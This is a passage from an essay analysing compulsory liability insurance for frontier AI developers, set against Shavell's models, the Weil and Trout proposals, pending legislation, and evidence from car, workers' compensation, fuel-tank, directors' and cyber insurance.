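Researchers would do better to compare companies by the law that governs their insurance. That law often depends on where a company has its headquarters, so the owners of two chemical plants in the same county might be under different rules. When a state's highest court first decided whether companies could insure punitive damages, researchers could compare plants owned by companies based in that state with similar plants nearby whose owners were based elsewhere. This would be much like Akey and Appel's study.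 Researchers would have to group companies with offshore cover separately, because the decision would change little for them.

Australia may offer a cleaner test, because its bans are recent, began in different years and are harder to avoid. Researchers could use insurers' records to identify employers that had cover for safety fines before the ban, then compare serious injuries there with those at similar employers that had never bought it.

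Suppose injuries fell from 10 to 9 per thousand workers at the employers that lost their insurance and from 10 to 9.6 at the others, a difference of 0.6. If the same difference was only 0.1 over those years in states without a ban, the estimated effect of the ban would be a reduction of 0.5 injuries per thousand workers, or 5 percent.

The second group is needed because lawmakers changed other rules at about the same time. New South Wales increased its safety fines in the same law that banned the insurance, and Victoria had introduced a crime of workplace manslaughter the year before. Those changes affected both groups of employers, but only one group lost its insurance. Researchers would still need to check that the groups had been improving at the same rate before the ban, since employers that buy insurance against fines may differ from those that don't.

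## The case for compulsory insurance

Supporters of compulsory insurance worry more about developers that can't pay a large judgment than about those that could pay but would rather have an insurer do it. A ban on insuring penalties targets the second group. Compulsory insurance puts an insurer's capital behind judgments too large for the developer, so victims can collect more. It also gives insurers a reason to inspect developers, because they lose money if they misjudge a developer's safety. Supporters want the law to require this cover because developers that can't pay a large judgment have the least reason to buy it voluntarily.

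### How cover changes the developer's decision

The developer in the running example has $100 billion in assets and a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. It declined a $2 billion precaution that would halve that chance, because the precaution would have saved it only $0.5 billion a year. Suppose the law requires it to buy $500 billion of cover, and the insurer charges a fair price based on the care it observes. The premium is $5 billion a year without the precaution and $2.5 billion with it. The $2.5 billion saving is more than the precaution costs, so the developer takes the precaution.

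With $5 billion of cover, the precaution cuts the premium by only $25 million, so the developer still doesn't take it. If the insurer can't tell whether the precaution is in place, it charges the same premium either way, however large the policy.

| Compulsory cover | Yearly premium without the precaution | Yearly premium with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
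| $2 billion | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| $5 billion | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| $20 billion | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |

The developer needs about $300 billion of cover before the precaution pays for itself, counting the $0.5 billion it already saves on its own assets. Trout estimates that private insurers could provide at most about $20 billion for one company. So no available policy would change the developer's decision through its price alone.

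A mandate has much more effect when the developer is small and the accident is smaller. Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets has a 2 percent yearly chance of causing a $20 billion accident, and could halve that chance for $100 million a year. Without insurance, the company can lose only its $1 billion, so the precaution saves it an average of $10 million a year and it declines. If it must buy $20 billion of cover at a premium that reflects its precautions, the precaution cuts the premium by $200 million a year, so the company takes the precaution. It then spends $300 million a year on the precaution and the cover. If its product can't earn that much, the company will have to withdraw the product, which supporters of a mandate would count as a success.

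### Insurance or minimum assets

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares an insurance mandate with a simpler rule that bars anyone who owns less than a set sum from a dangerous activity. The simpler rule keeps out the people with least to lose, who would take the least care. But it doesn't make the people it lets in more careful, and it shuts out some whose activity would do more good than harm. Under the insurance mandate, people who own too little may still take part if they buy enough cover to make up the difference.

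Shavell proved that if insurers can observe care, the best insurance rule always does better than the best asset rule. Suppose the best asset rule requires people to own at least $50,000. A legislature could instead require them to hold as much cover as a $50,000 premium buys. People who own less can't take part under either rule. But those who own more, and still have to buy cover, now pay for a larger share of the harm they might do. They take more care, and some give up activities that weren't worth the risk.

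A rule requiring developers to hold $600 billion in assets would exclude every developer in the earlier table, including the one with $500 billion. A rule that let them meet the same requirement with assets and insurance combined would admit the developer with $100 billion if it could find roughly $500 billion of cover, and would give it a reason to pay for the precaution.

The result can reverse when insurers can't observe care. One reason is ordinary moral hazard in companies that could have paid for an accident themselves. Another, which Shavell identified, is that paying the premium leaves a company with less to lose. This applies even to a company that the accident would bankrupt with or without insurance. In the running example, a flat $5 billion premium reduces the developer's assets to $95 billion, so the precaution is worth $475 million a year to it instead of $500 million.

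Shavell built an example in which this second effect is decisive. An accident costs $100,000, and spending $2,490 on care lowers its probability from 15 to 10 percent. Half the population owns $20,000 and the other half $50,000. A rule requiring $50,000 in assets admits only the richer half, who take care because it reduces their expected loss by 5 percent of $50,000, or $2,500. An insurance rule would have to require about $87,000 of cover to keep out the poorer half, who take no care. At that level the richer half must also buy cover, and the premium leaves them with less than $46,340 to lose. Care then reduces their expected loss by less than $2,320, which is below the $2,490 it costs, so they stop taking it.

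The margin between 2.5 and 2.49 is deliberately thin, so the example shows that a mandate can backfire but not that it usually will. Shavell also gave an example where compulsory insurance works better than an asset requirement even though the insurer can't observe its customers' behavior. An accident again costs 100 and has a 10 percent chance of happening, however careful people are. Two-thirds of people would gain 5 from the activity, less than the expected harm of 10, and the rest would gain 15. An asset requirement must be set at 50 to deter the first group, but that also excludes anyone in the second group who owns less than 50. Full insurance costs 10, so only people in the second group want to take part, and they can if they can afford the premium.

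The same thing happens with the AI agent that earns its developer $3 billion a year and causes $10 billion of expected harm. A $5 billion premium would stop its release even if the insurer knew nothing about the developer's precautions, but a $50 million premium for $5 billion of cover would not stop it.

Shavell's main model is about individuals. He thought the case for requiring companies to insure depends on whom they might hurt. If the victims are customers who understand the risk, they will pay less for a dangerous product, and compulsory insurance tends to do more harm than good. If the victims are strangers, as in the power-grid blackout, the case is much the same as for individuals, and slightly stronger because a company that can borrow against future profits can afford a premium that a poor individual can't.

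He also mentioned the opposite policy, banning liability insurance. A ban can make people more careful if they dislike risk and would otherwise insure against losing what little they have. The argument is weaker for companies, which economists usually treat as risk-neutral, because a risk-neutral, judgment-proof company wouldn't buy cover anyway.

His model assumes that care makes accidents less likely. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, found that if care makes accidents smaller instead, it could be best to completely exclude people who can't pay. That matters for AI because many precautions, such as shutting down a rogue agent quickly, limit the damage instead of preventing the accident. If a disaster would bankrupt the developer either way, neither the developer nor an insurer with a $20 billion policy gains by making it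 smaller.

### Insurers in place of hired auditors

Weil's July 2026 proposal is a response to a different plan for private oversight. Several bills would have the government license independent verification organizations, private companies that assess whether a developer manages its risks properly. Developers would typically choose and pay their own verifier. Weil compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies issuing securities could shop around for a favorable rating. The government could revoke the licenses of lenient verifiers, but to do so it would need the technical expertise that private verifiers were meant to supply because the government lacked it.

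Weil would have insurers assess the safety of AI models. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, but it wouldn't have to decide which models are safe. An insurer could hire the same specialists a verifier would, or pay an independent firm to evaluate the model. The firm would then be working for a client that wants an accurate assessment.

Weil finds a precedent in Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of electrical goods. Fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they were paying for buildings that burned down. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, and Weil thinks this still works because people who buy a toaster might be burned by it themselves. Buyers of an AI agent have less reason to care whether it attacks somebody else's computers.

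Policies would run for a year and cover all of a developer's activities rather than a single model. The insurer would set the premium from what it could observe in advance, such as the computing power used in training, safety test results and how widely the developer deploys its models. It would reassess the developer after a major change, such as a new frontier training run, a decision to publish a model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run it), or the appearance of abilities that earlier tests hadn't covered. Minor updates would stay under the existing policy. The insurer would charge more where the evidence was unclear, so a developer could lower its premium by letting outsiders examine its systems.

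Developers would also choose and pay their insurers, so they could still shop for a lenient one. Weil answers that a lenient insurer pays for its mistakes in claims. This is true of frequent accidents, but an insurer can underprice a rare one for years without noticing. An insurer covering a disaster with a 1 percent yearly chance has a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a claim, compared with 35 percent for an accident with a 10 percent yearly chance, such as the one-city blackout. An executive who underprices the rarer risk to win business will probably have changed jobs before anyone finds out.

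Weil concedes that for extreme catastrophes an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, because the loss would bankrupt it. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments and bear liability for false ones, and keep public regulators watching the risks that premiums do not reflect. He also expects better protection against model theft, stronger containment and closer monitoring of agents to reduce both ordinary claims and the chance of a catastrophe.

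Weil's argument has to depend mainly on this overlap, because the policy limit restricts what an insurer will demand. A mandate gives the insurer great power, since a developer that can't get cover can't operate. But with $20 billion at stake on a 1 percent risk, the insurer saves an expected $100 million a year from the $2 billion precaution. It would insist on that precaution only if doing so also prevented many smaller accidents.

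### Trout's two mandates

Trout thinks the wrong mandate would achieve almost nothing, and contrasts a poor design with a better one.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that deploy AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| Losses covered | Many kinds, mostly small and frequent | Specified catastrophes |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
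| Exclusions | Insurers may write in many | None for infrastructure failure, weapons of mass destruction or widespread failures of AI agents |
| Who may provide cover | Almost any insurer, including the developer's own | Only insurers with high credit ratings, and no pure captives |

Under the broad mandate, Trout expects several insurers to compete for customers by charging too little, then wait to see what claims arrive. They would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The largest technology companies would buy cover from pure captives, which insure only their parent company and have little reason to contradict it about how risky a launch is.

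The narrow mandate would force somebody to study the risks that insurers prefer to exclude, but insurers might refuse to sell the cover. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few would offer up to several hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly price of 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit. Cover much above $500 million would probably be unavailable.

Trout therefore wants the government to encourage frontier developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If they don't, the government should threaten to make the insurance industry set up a joint underwriting association, a pool in which many insurers share one risk. The mutual would be cheaper because it would return any surplus to its members. It could borrow its members' engineers, and members would have a reason to watch one another because each would help pay for the others' accidents. American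 nuclear operators own such a mutual. The pool would charge more and probably do less to prevent accidents, but Trout still considers it a good second choice.

If the 6 to 10 percent price held for a $2 billion policy, the premium would be $120 million to $200 million a year. Anthropic could easily afford that, but a developer with $30 million in yearly revenue, the figure Trout reported for Mistral, could not. Trout suggests scaling the required cover to a company's level of activity if the mandate extends to smaller developers.

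Even a high mandate of $2 billion would cover only 0.2% of a $1 trillion disaster. In the running example, it would reduce the developer's bill for the precaution by $10 million a year. The better reason to adopt Trout's design is that it would create an institution whose only job was to study these catastrophes, and that institution could require basic precautions as a condition of cover.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would presumably gain from greater demand for AI insurance, though according to the article the company did not fund the research. Trout's predictions about prices and supply also rest partly on private conversations that nobody else can check.

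### What a mandate would have to settle

#### Who must insure

Shavell's insurance rule exempts anyone who already owns the required amount. Trout would not let developers meet the mandate with their own assets, because a rich developer may still be overconfident or in too much of a hurry. Shavell's exemption is right if the main problem is that developers can't pay, since a developer with $200 billion gains nothing by insuring a $2 billion loss. But if the problem is bad judgment, the mandate's purpose is outside inspection, which the richest developers need too. Trout's version seems better for companies racing to release new models, provided the insurer really inspects them.

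#### From which stage

Developers should have to carry insurance before they start a frontier training run or first test a dangerous ability, whichever comes earlier. A requirement that began at a model's release would have missed the July 2026 breach, which happened during testing. Weil's policies would apply early enough because they cover all of a developer's activities.

#### The limit

Shavell's results imply that developers would take too much care if the limit were set above the possible harm. The more practical danger is setting it above what insurers will sell, since developers would then have to stop work regardless of how careful they were. A legislature could avoid this by starting at an amount the market can provide and raising it as a mutual builds up capital.

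#### The deductible

Weil wants developers to pay part of each loss themselves. On a $1 billion accident, a $500 million deductible would leave the developer with half the incentive to take precautions that it would have had without insurance, even if its premium didn't depend on those precautions. On a $1 trillion disaster, the deductible would make no difference, because the developer would lose everything anyway. A small developer might not be able to pay the deductible, so the insurer should have to pay victims in full, up to the policy limit, and then recover the deductible from the developer.

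#### Penalties

A compulsory policy should cover compensation but not punitive damages, even in states that allow companies to insure them. Suppose a developer with few assets has a $2 billion policy and causes $1.5 billion of harm. If an early plaintiff won $1 billion in punitive damages and the insurer paid it under the policy, only $1 billion would remain to compensate for the $1.5 billion of harm. Near-miss awards that don't require proof of recklessness are a harder case. A developer might reasonably insure them, but under a separate limit, so that they don't use up the money meant for victims.

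### Pricing without loss data

Insurers have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. Weil replies that they began covering satellite launches and nuclear reactors without a record of past claims. They can set a price at which they are willing to take the risk without knowing its exact probability.

Cyber insurance offers some support, because American insurers had charged enough to absorb a major attack. NotPetya, a destructive cyberattack in 2017, cost insurers about $3 billion, but according to figures collected by Trout, American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of their premiums in claims that year.

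That kind of accuracy isn't enough for Shavell's result, however. Suppose an insurer sells $500 billion of cover to two developers, one with the precaution and one without, and can't tell them apart. It charges both $3.75 billion, the average of the two fair prices. It breaks even in the long run, but the careful developer gets no discount for its precaution. Trout accepts that Schwarcz and Wolff have shown how badly cyber insurers struggle to tell careful clients from careless ones, and accepts that AI insurers will struggle too.

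A crude premium could still be useful. Trout expects insurers to base premiums on things that are easy to verify, such as how widely a developer deploys its models and in which industries. This would discourage reckless expansion even if it didn't reward better containment. Insurers can also require safeguards without knowing exactly how much each one is worth, as cyber insurers do when they make customers use a second login step. The objection defeats the claim that premiums will guide developers to the right level of care, but a more modest case for a mandate remains.

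### Insurers deciding who may build

Under a mandate, an insurer could shut down a developer by refusing to cover it. Weil is comfortable with a developer slowing down or changing course because it can't afford the premium, on the grounds that a high premium means its practices are dangerous. This is persuasive when the premium reflects the risk, but insurers that are unsure of the risk may charge far more. Suppose an agent is worth $20 billion a year and causes $10 billion of expected harm, so society should want the developer to release it. If the law required full cover for a $1 trillion disaster and uncertain insurers charged 6 percent, the premium would be $60 billion and the developer would have to withdraw the agent.

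A lower limit greatly reduces this problem, since 6 percent of $2 billion is only $120 million. But a mutual run by the leading developers would have another reason to turn applicants away, because the applicants would be competing with those developers. The law should make the mutual accept any developer that meets published safety conditions, and give rejected applicants a quick appeal to a regulator.

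### Lobbying and public regulation

Insurers that must cover AI developers would profit if courts and legislatures reduced the developers' liability, and could lobby for that. Trout answers that lawyers for injured people lobby in the other direction, and that a study of the major American liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little evidence that the insurance lobby had much influence.

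A mutual would be a more worrying lobbyist than an ordinary insurer, because developers would own it. Trout also points out a problem with any monopoly insurer under negligence law. Courts often judge reasonable care by what the rest of the industry does, so an insurer that covers the whole industry can keep claims down by keeping standards low, and may not want to pay for research that would raise them. Strict liability removes this incentive because developers owe damages whatever the industry standard is. A legislature that wants a single specialized insurer would do well to adopt strict liability for the catastrophes that insurer covers.

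Another fear is that lawmakers will leave safety to insurers and never build a capable public regulator. Trout calls this concern well warranted, but notes that insurers sometimes develop a safety measure and then ask the government to require it of everyone, as they did with airbags. Similarly, CSIS explains that a body founded by fire insurers in 1896 still drafts many American fire codes, which state and local governments almost always turn into law.

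Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance premiums stop reflecting the danger AI poses if the law protects developers from being sued.

### Paying for the same injury twice

Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could leave people worse off even if it prevented some accidents, an objection that most of its supporters overlook. Many victims already have their own insurance, such as health insurance. If AI companies become liable for far more injuries, their liability insurers will cover losses that the victims' policies also cover. The public pays for both, through its own premiums and higher prices for AI products.

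Liability is an expensive way to deliver money to victims. Shavell cites a 2002 industry study that found victims received only 42 percent of what defendants paid in American injury cases, with much of the rest going to lawyers. At that rate, delivering $1 of compensation costs about $2.40.

Geistfeld's argument is convincing for routine injuries, and it is another reason to prefer Trout's narrow mandate to the broad one. The argument is much weaker for catastrophes, because victims have little cover to duplicate. In the Lloyd's blackout scenario, victims' insurers paid less than a tenth of the loss. Suppose the developer in the running example has $500 billion of cover and takes the precaution, so its insurer expects to pay $2.5 billion a year in claims. If a tenth of that duplicates other policies, the waste is about $250 million a year. The precaution prevents $5 billion of expected harm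 for $2 billion, a net gain of $3 billion. Legal costs would use up some of that gain, but the waste from duplicated insurance would be much smaller than the gain.

### Where legislation stands

The bill closest to Weil's proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026. It would make AI developers hire licensed verifiers if, over three years, they took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The bill doesn't mention insurance, and it wouldn't require developers to post a bond or show that they could pay for a disaster.

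The bill has some protection against lenient verifiers. They must show that they are independent of the AI industry, and they must send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time. They can lose their licenses if models they approved turn out to be unsafe. But the bill gives them almost complete immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. A verifier that carelessly approved the agent behind the $50 billion blackout would owe nothing to the owners of the ruined food.

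Weil thinks Congress could add an insurance requirement by amending this bill. It would also need to change the size threshold to reach the smaller developers that are least able to pay. In the meantime, the FRONTIER Act could complicate state mandates, because it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas including third-party auditing. It might therefore block states from requiring developers to let insurers inspect and certify their safety practices, even if states could still require them to hold insurance.

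Other proposals in Congress focus on liability and federal oversight. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes talks on letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Several senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

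The Future of Life Institute's model state bills would likewise expand liability without ensuring that developers could pay. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes a bill that would impose strict liability when a frontier model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures 500, does $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. The summary lists no insurance requirement. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, another of the institute's bills, would treat frontier models as products and doesn't require insurance either. Strict liability would make it easier for the blackout's victims to win their cases, but a small developer would still go bankrupt before paying most of them.

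In October 2020, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. Its draft capped compensation at €2 million for deaths and injuries and €1 million for property damage and certain other losses, so the required policies would have been far too small for a catastrophe. The Commission's 2022 proposal left out both strict liability and compulsory insurance, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

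In February 2026 an Illinois senator introduced a bill that would instead protect frontier developers from civil liability for catastrophic harm, and OpenAI later backed it, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The protection would apply only to developers that had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, as Tolomia explains in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (2026). A merely careless developer could therefore qualify. Its insurer would then expect to pay nothing for the $1 trillion disaster, and would have no reason to lower the premium if the developer took the $2 billion precaution.

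## Whether insurance makes the insured more careful or less

Supporters of compulsory insurance expect an insurer to inspect a developer and charge it less for being careful. Skeptics expect the insurer to collect its premium and check very little, leaving the developer with less to lose and no new reason to take care. Researchers have studied drivers, employers, gas stations, company directors and businesses insured against hacking, and found examples of both effects. Which effect occurs depends largely on what the insurer can see.

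### Insurers as private regulators

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers can regulate safety better than governments in some areas. Once an insurer has sold a policy, it gains from every accident it prevents. It has claims records from thousands of customers, and it competes with other insurers. If it finds a cheap precaution, it can require customers to take it, cut their premiums by more than the precaution costs, and win business from its rivals.

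A shorter version, the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, gives examples. Car insurers offered discounts, often of 20 percent, for a hidden transmitter that helps recover stolen cars. Pollution insurers send engineers to examine landfills and advise the owners. Liability insurers do more than set prices and inspect. Baker and Swedloff, in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, list seven ways they regulate, including research, contract design and work with public regulators.

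Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, replied in 2022 that most of these efforts only limit a problem that insurance itself creates. In an earlier example, full cover at a fixed premium led a developer to skip a $100,000 precaution that would have reduced expected losses by $300,000 a year. An insurer can persuade the developer to take the precaution by offering a discount. But the developer would have taken it without any insurance, so the public is no safer than if the developer were uninsured.

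Trout's proposed test is whether insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard. Suppose an industry would have 10 accidents a year without insurance. Its members buy cover, become less careful and have 12. If their insurers then begin inspections that prevent one accident a year, the total falls to 11, which is still more than without insurance. The inspections have to prevent at least three accidents a year for insurance to make the industry safer.

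Studies often measure how much safer insured people become, without comparing them with uninsured people. For example, Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman found that American drivers who let an insurer monitor their driving became 30 percent safer. All of those drivers already had insurance, so this is good evidence that monitoring makes drivers safer, but not that insurance does.

### Compulsory car insurance

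Massachusetts was the first American state to make drivers buy insurance, in 1927. Most others waited until after 1970, and 45 states had such a law by 1997. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, used these changes in the law to study whether people drive less carefully once they are insured. Their data covered all 50 states and Washington DC from 1970 to 1998.

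Cohen and Dehejia tried to isolate the drivers who bought insurance only because a new law made them. Comparing states with many and few uninsured drivers would be misleading, because people may be more likely to buy insurance where roads are dangerous. The study's method, called instrumental variables, treats the law as an outside cause of changes in how many people have insurance. It works only if the law affects road deaths solely through its effect on how many people are insured.

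The laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of about 12.9 percent. Each one-point fall in that share raised road deaths by about 2 percent. Multiplying the two implies that a typical law raised deaths by nearly 5 percent.

However, when Cohen and Dehejia compared road deaths with and without the laws directly, they found no clear effect. The estimate was slightly negative over the whole period and slightly positive in the years close to each law's passage, and neither was statistically significant. They suggest that drivers who stayed uninsured drove more carefully to avoid attention, because they were now breaking the law. This is plausible, but it means that the laws affected deaths in more than one way, which the method does not allow for. Cohen and Dehejia reply that this problem would make their estimate of moral hazard too low.

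*On the Road Again* found that increases in the minimum cover states required were associated with higher rates of road deaths between 1982 and 2006, as moral hazard would predict.

Drivers with few assets, like judgment-proof AI developers, have little reason to buy liability insurance voluntarily. Compulsory insurance gave their victims an insurer to collect from, but insurers couldn't monitor how these drivers drove. The evidence that compulsory insurance did harm is only suggestive, but none of it supports the idea that requiring insurance will by itself make people careful.

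### Workers' compensation

Insurers seem to have done better in workplaces. American employers owe benefits to workers injured on the job, whoever was at fault, and states generally require them to insure against this cost. Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, combined a 1982 household survey with federal records of deaths at work. They estimated that fatality rates would be more than 20 percent higher without workers' compensation. The incentive to avoid higher premiums apparently outweighed any moral hazard.

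That incentive comes from experience rating, which bases an employer's premium on its own past claims. Suppose an employer with 10,000 workers reduces its injury claims by $1 million a year. Its insurer has enough claims to see that the improvement is real and can lower the premium. A shop with five workers might go years without an injury whether or not it was careful, so its premium depends mostly on the average for its trade. Consistent with this, the Cato Institute reports that the safety gains from experience rating are clearest at larger firms.

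The 20 percent figure is an estimate for a hypothetical United States without workers' compensation, based on a single survey year. Abolishing the system would remove the employer's duty to pay benefits as well as its insurance, so we can't tell from the estimate how much of the gain came from insurers. An employer that had to pay the same benefits itself might be just as careful as an insured one.

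Premiums that respond to risk also give employers a reason to misreport it. An insurer charges more for a roofer than for a clerk, so an employer can save money by giving roofing work to someone it calls a clerk. Makowsky and Bacon (2023) looked for this misclassification in accident investigations. When new laws made workers' compensation more expensive, the extra pay employees received for the risk of dying in tasks outside their official duties rose. Makowsky and Bacon conclude that misclassification is widespread. An AI developer could similarly describe a major training run as a minor update.

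### Underground fuel tanks

Gas stations provide stronger evidence that risk-based premiums work. Federal rules require owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they can pay to clean up a leak. Many states helped by creating public funds that paid for clean-ups and charged owners the same fee regardless of risk. When Michigan's fund ran out of money in the 1990s, owners there had to turn to private insurers, which charged more for old and poorly protected tanks.

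Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied the switch to private insurance in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), using 14 years of records from individual stations. They estimated that it reduced leaks by more than 20 percent, preventing over 3,000 leaks in eight years, a benefit worth more than $400 million.

This study compares private insurance with a flat-fee state fund, which corresponds to the industry that had 12 accidents a year. It therefore doesn't show whether privately insured owners were more careful than owners with no insurance. It does show that an insurer can undo much of the moral hazard if it can observe the risk and charge for it.

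Trout uses research on tank leaks and oil spills to argue that insurance works best against catastrophic pollution and has sometimes made matters worse when pollution is frequent and minor. But the Michigan figures work out at about $130,000 per leak, and insurers could study thousands of leaks to learn which tanks were likely to fail. The $50 billion blackout would cost almost 400,000 times as much, and nobody would have thousands of earlier blackouts to learn from.

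### Company directors

For *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2006), Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people who work in directors' and officers' insurance. This insurance pays out when, for example, shareholders sue over misleading accounts. They found that insurers did not monitor companies while a policy was running, even though a large company's policy is worth more to an insurer than a gas station's. The insurers also did little to control legal costs once a lawsuit began.

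Baker and Griffith explained this by noting that managers choose the insurance while shareholders pay for it. Managers don't want an insurer to interfere in how they run the company, and an insurer that tried would probably lose the sale. The study relied on interviews and did not measure misconduct, so it can't rule out that high premiums deterred some companies. But the same problem could arise in frontier AI, where the executives who want to launch a model quickly would also choose the insurer.

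### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest parallel to AI insurance, and Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, regard it as a failure of regulation by insurance. The market grew after California passed a law in 2002 requiring companies to report breaches of personal data. Customers who learned of a breach could sue, and insurers began to cover the legal costs. By 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security was holding meetings on how to expand the market, hoping that insurers would spread good security practices as fire insurers had spread sprinklers.

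#### What insurers asked for

Insurers used long questionnaires to ask applicants whether they encrypted their data, had a plan for responding to an attack, installed software updates regularly, and required a second login step as well as a password. Some insurers made particular controls a condition of cover.

A company could answer all of this truthfully and still be easy to attack. It might encrypt its data badly, or forget to turn on the second login step for some old accounts. Finding such gaps takes technical experts and a lot of testing. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, brokers and customers pressed insurers to keep assessments light, and an insurer that insisted on more could lose business to competitors.

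Most insurers based premiums on a company's revenue and industry. A company that spent more on security paid the same premium as before, while its insurer kept most of the benefit.

Insurers also had trouble finding out which controls worked. Companies rarely had to report attacks other than breaches of personal data, and most preferred not to. Attackers changed their methods when defenses improved, so old claims were a poor guide to new ones. A surge of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

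#### How lawyers kept the evidence from insurers

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than sixty lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* to find out why insurers had not learned more from the cyberattacks whose losses they covered.

In the United States, a company can usually keep its communications with its lawyers out of court. This protection, called privilege, can extend to an outside investigator hired by the lawyer to help give legal advice. After an attack, companies therefore call a lawyer first, and the lawyer hires and directs the technical experts. To strengthen the claim of privilege, lawyers often tell the experts not to recommend security improvements or speak directly to the company's staff. Increasingly, lawyers also ask the experts not to write a final report.

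Sharing a report with an insurer might forfeit legal privilege, so insurers almost never receive anything in writing and usually get a phone call in which a lawyer answers a few factual questions. Some lawyers showed slides but would not let the insurer copy or photograph them. One insurer compared the process to a game of telephone because the findings reached it third-hand and jumbled. An underwriter who rebuilt a company's ransomware model after the losses of 2020 admitted to relying on personal judgment because there was so little data.

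Insurers put up with this partly because they also pay for the lawsuits. A report that helps an insurer prevent future attacks can also help victims of the attack it describes win damages. Insurers also feared losing customers if they demanded reports, and some admitted they wouldn't know how to use them.

An AI insurer would have the same conflict. Suppose it covers $20 billion of losses from a disaster with a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and victims must prove carelessness to collect. If victims always won, the insurer would expect to pay $200 million a year. Halving the chance of the disaster would save it $100 million a year. Keeping so few written records that victims lose half their cases would save the same amount and cost no more than some legal fees. Strict liability makes that strategy less rewarding, though victims still have to prove what caused the disaster.

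*The Dark Side of Insurance* argues that insurers can gain from rising risks, because frightened companies buy more cover. When a cyber insurer pays a ransom, it also helps to finance the next attack. Trout notes that others dispute the general claim, and the ransomware losses of 2019 and 2020 show that insurers can lose heavily when risk rises unexpectedly.

#### Signs of improvement

Those losses made insurers more demanding. Schwarcz and colleagues heard of a foreign insurer that refused to pay a claim until it saw the investigators' report, and of another that had drafted a policy requiring customers to hand over such reports. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers with helping make the second login step standard. Two industry groups have begun to pool data on cyber losses.

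The questionnaires contained some useful information. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its customers' answers with their claims. Companies that automatically applied secure settings to their computers were almost six times less likely to suffer a successful attack. Companies that used the second login step everywhere they should were only 1.4 times less likely to suffer one. Companies with secure settings may also be better run in other ways, which could explain part of the difference. Still, the second login step, which is the control insurers are best known for demanding, was apparently far from the most effective.

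These developments weaken the claim that insurers cannot learn. But insurers needed about two decades and a great many claims to do so, and none of this evidence compares insured companies with similar uninsured ones. It is still unknown whether cyber insurance passes Trout's test.

### Would insurers do better with frontier AI?

A cyber insurer may have thousands of customers and can't afford to examine each one closely. An insurer of frontier AI would have only a handful. Trout reports hearing from people in the industry that policies with limits above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. If an insurer charged a developer $120 million a year for a $2 billion policy, it could keep 20 specialists at the developer's offices, at $1 million each, for a sixth of the premium.

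In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist compare AI insurance to Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance in Philadelphia, which rewarded safer building. All three have ties to a company that sells AI insurance, and two of them are founders. The comparison is generous to AI insurance, because fires were common and an inspector could look at a chimney.

Insurers with large customers can afford to inspect them but don't always do so, as the case of company directors' insurance shows. The table compares the five cases on three conditions that seem to matter more than customer size.

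| Type of insurance | Could insurers see the precautions? | Did they have many similar losses to learn from? | Did careful customers pay less? | Apparent effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory car insurance | Hardly | Yes | Partly | Possibly worse |
| Workers' compensation | Partly | Yes | Yes, at large employers | Better |
| Private fuel-tank insurance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Better than flat-fee state funds |
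| Directors' insurance | Poorly | No | Partly | No sign of loss prevention |
| Cyber insurance | Poorly | Yes, but attacks kept changing | Rarely | Little, with recent improvement |

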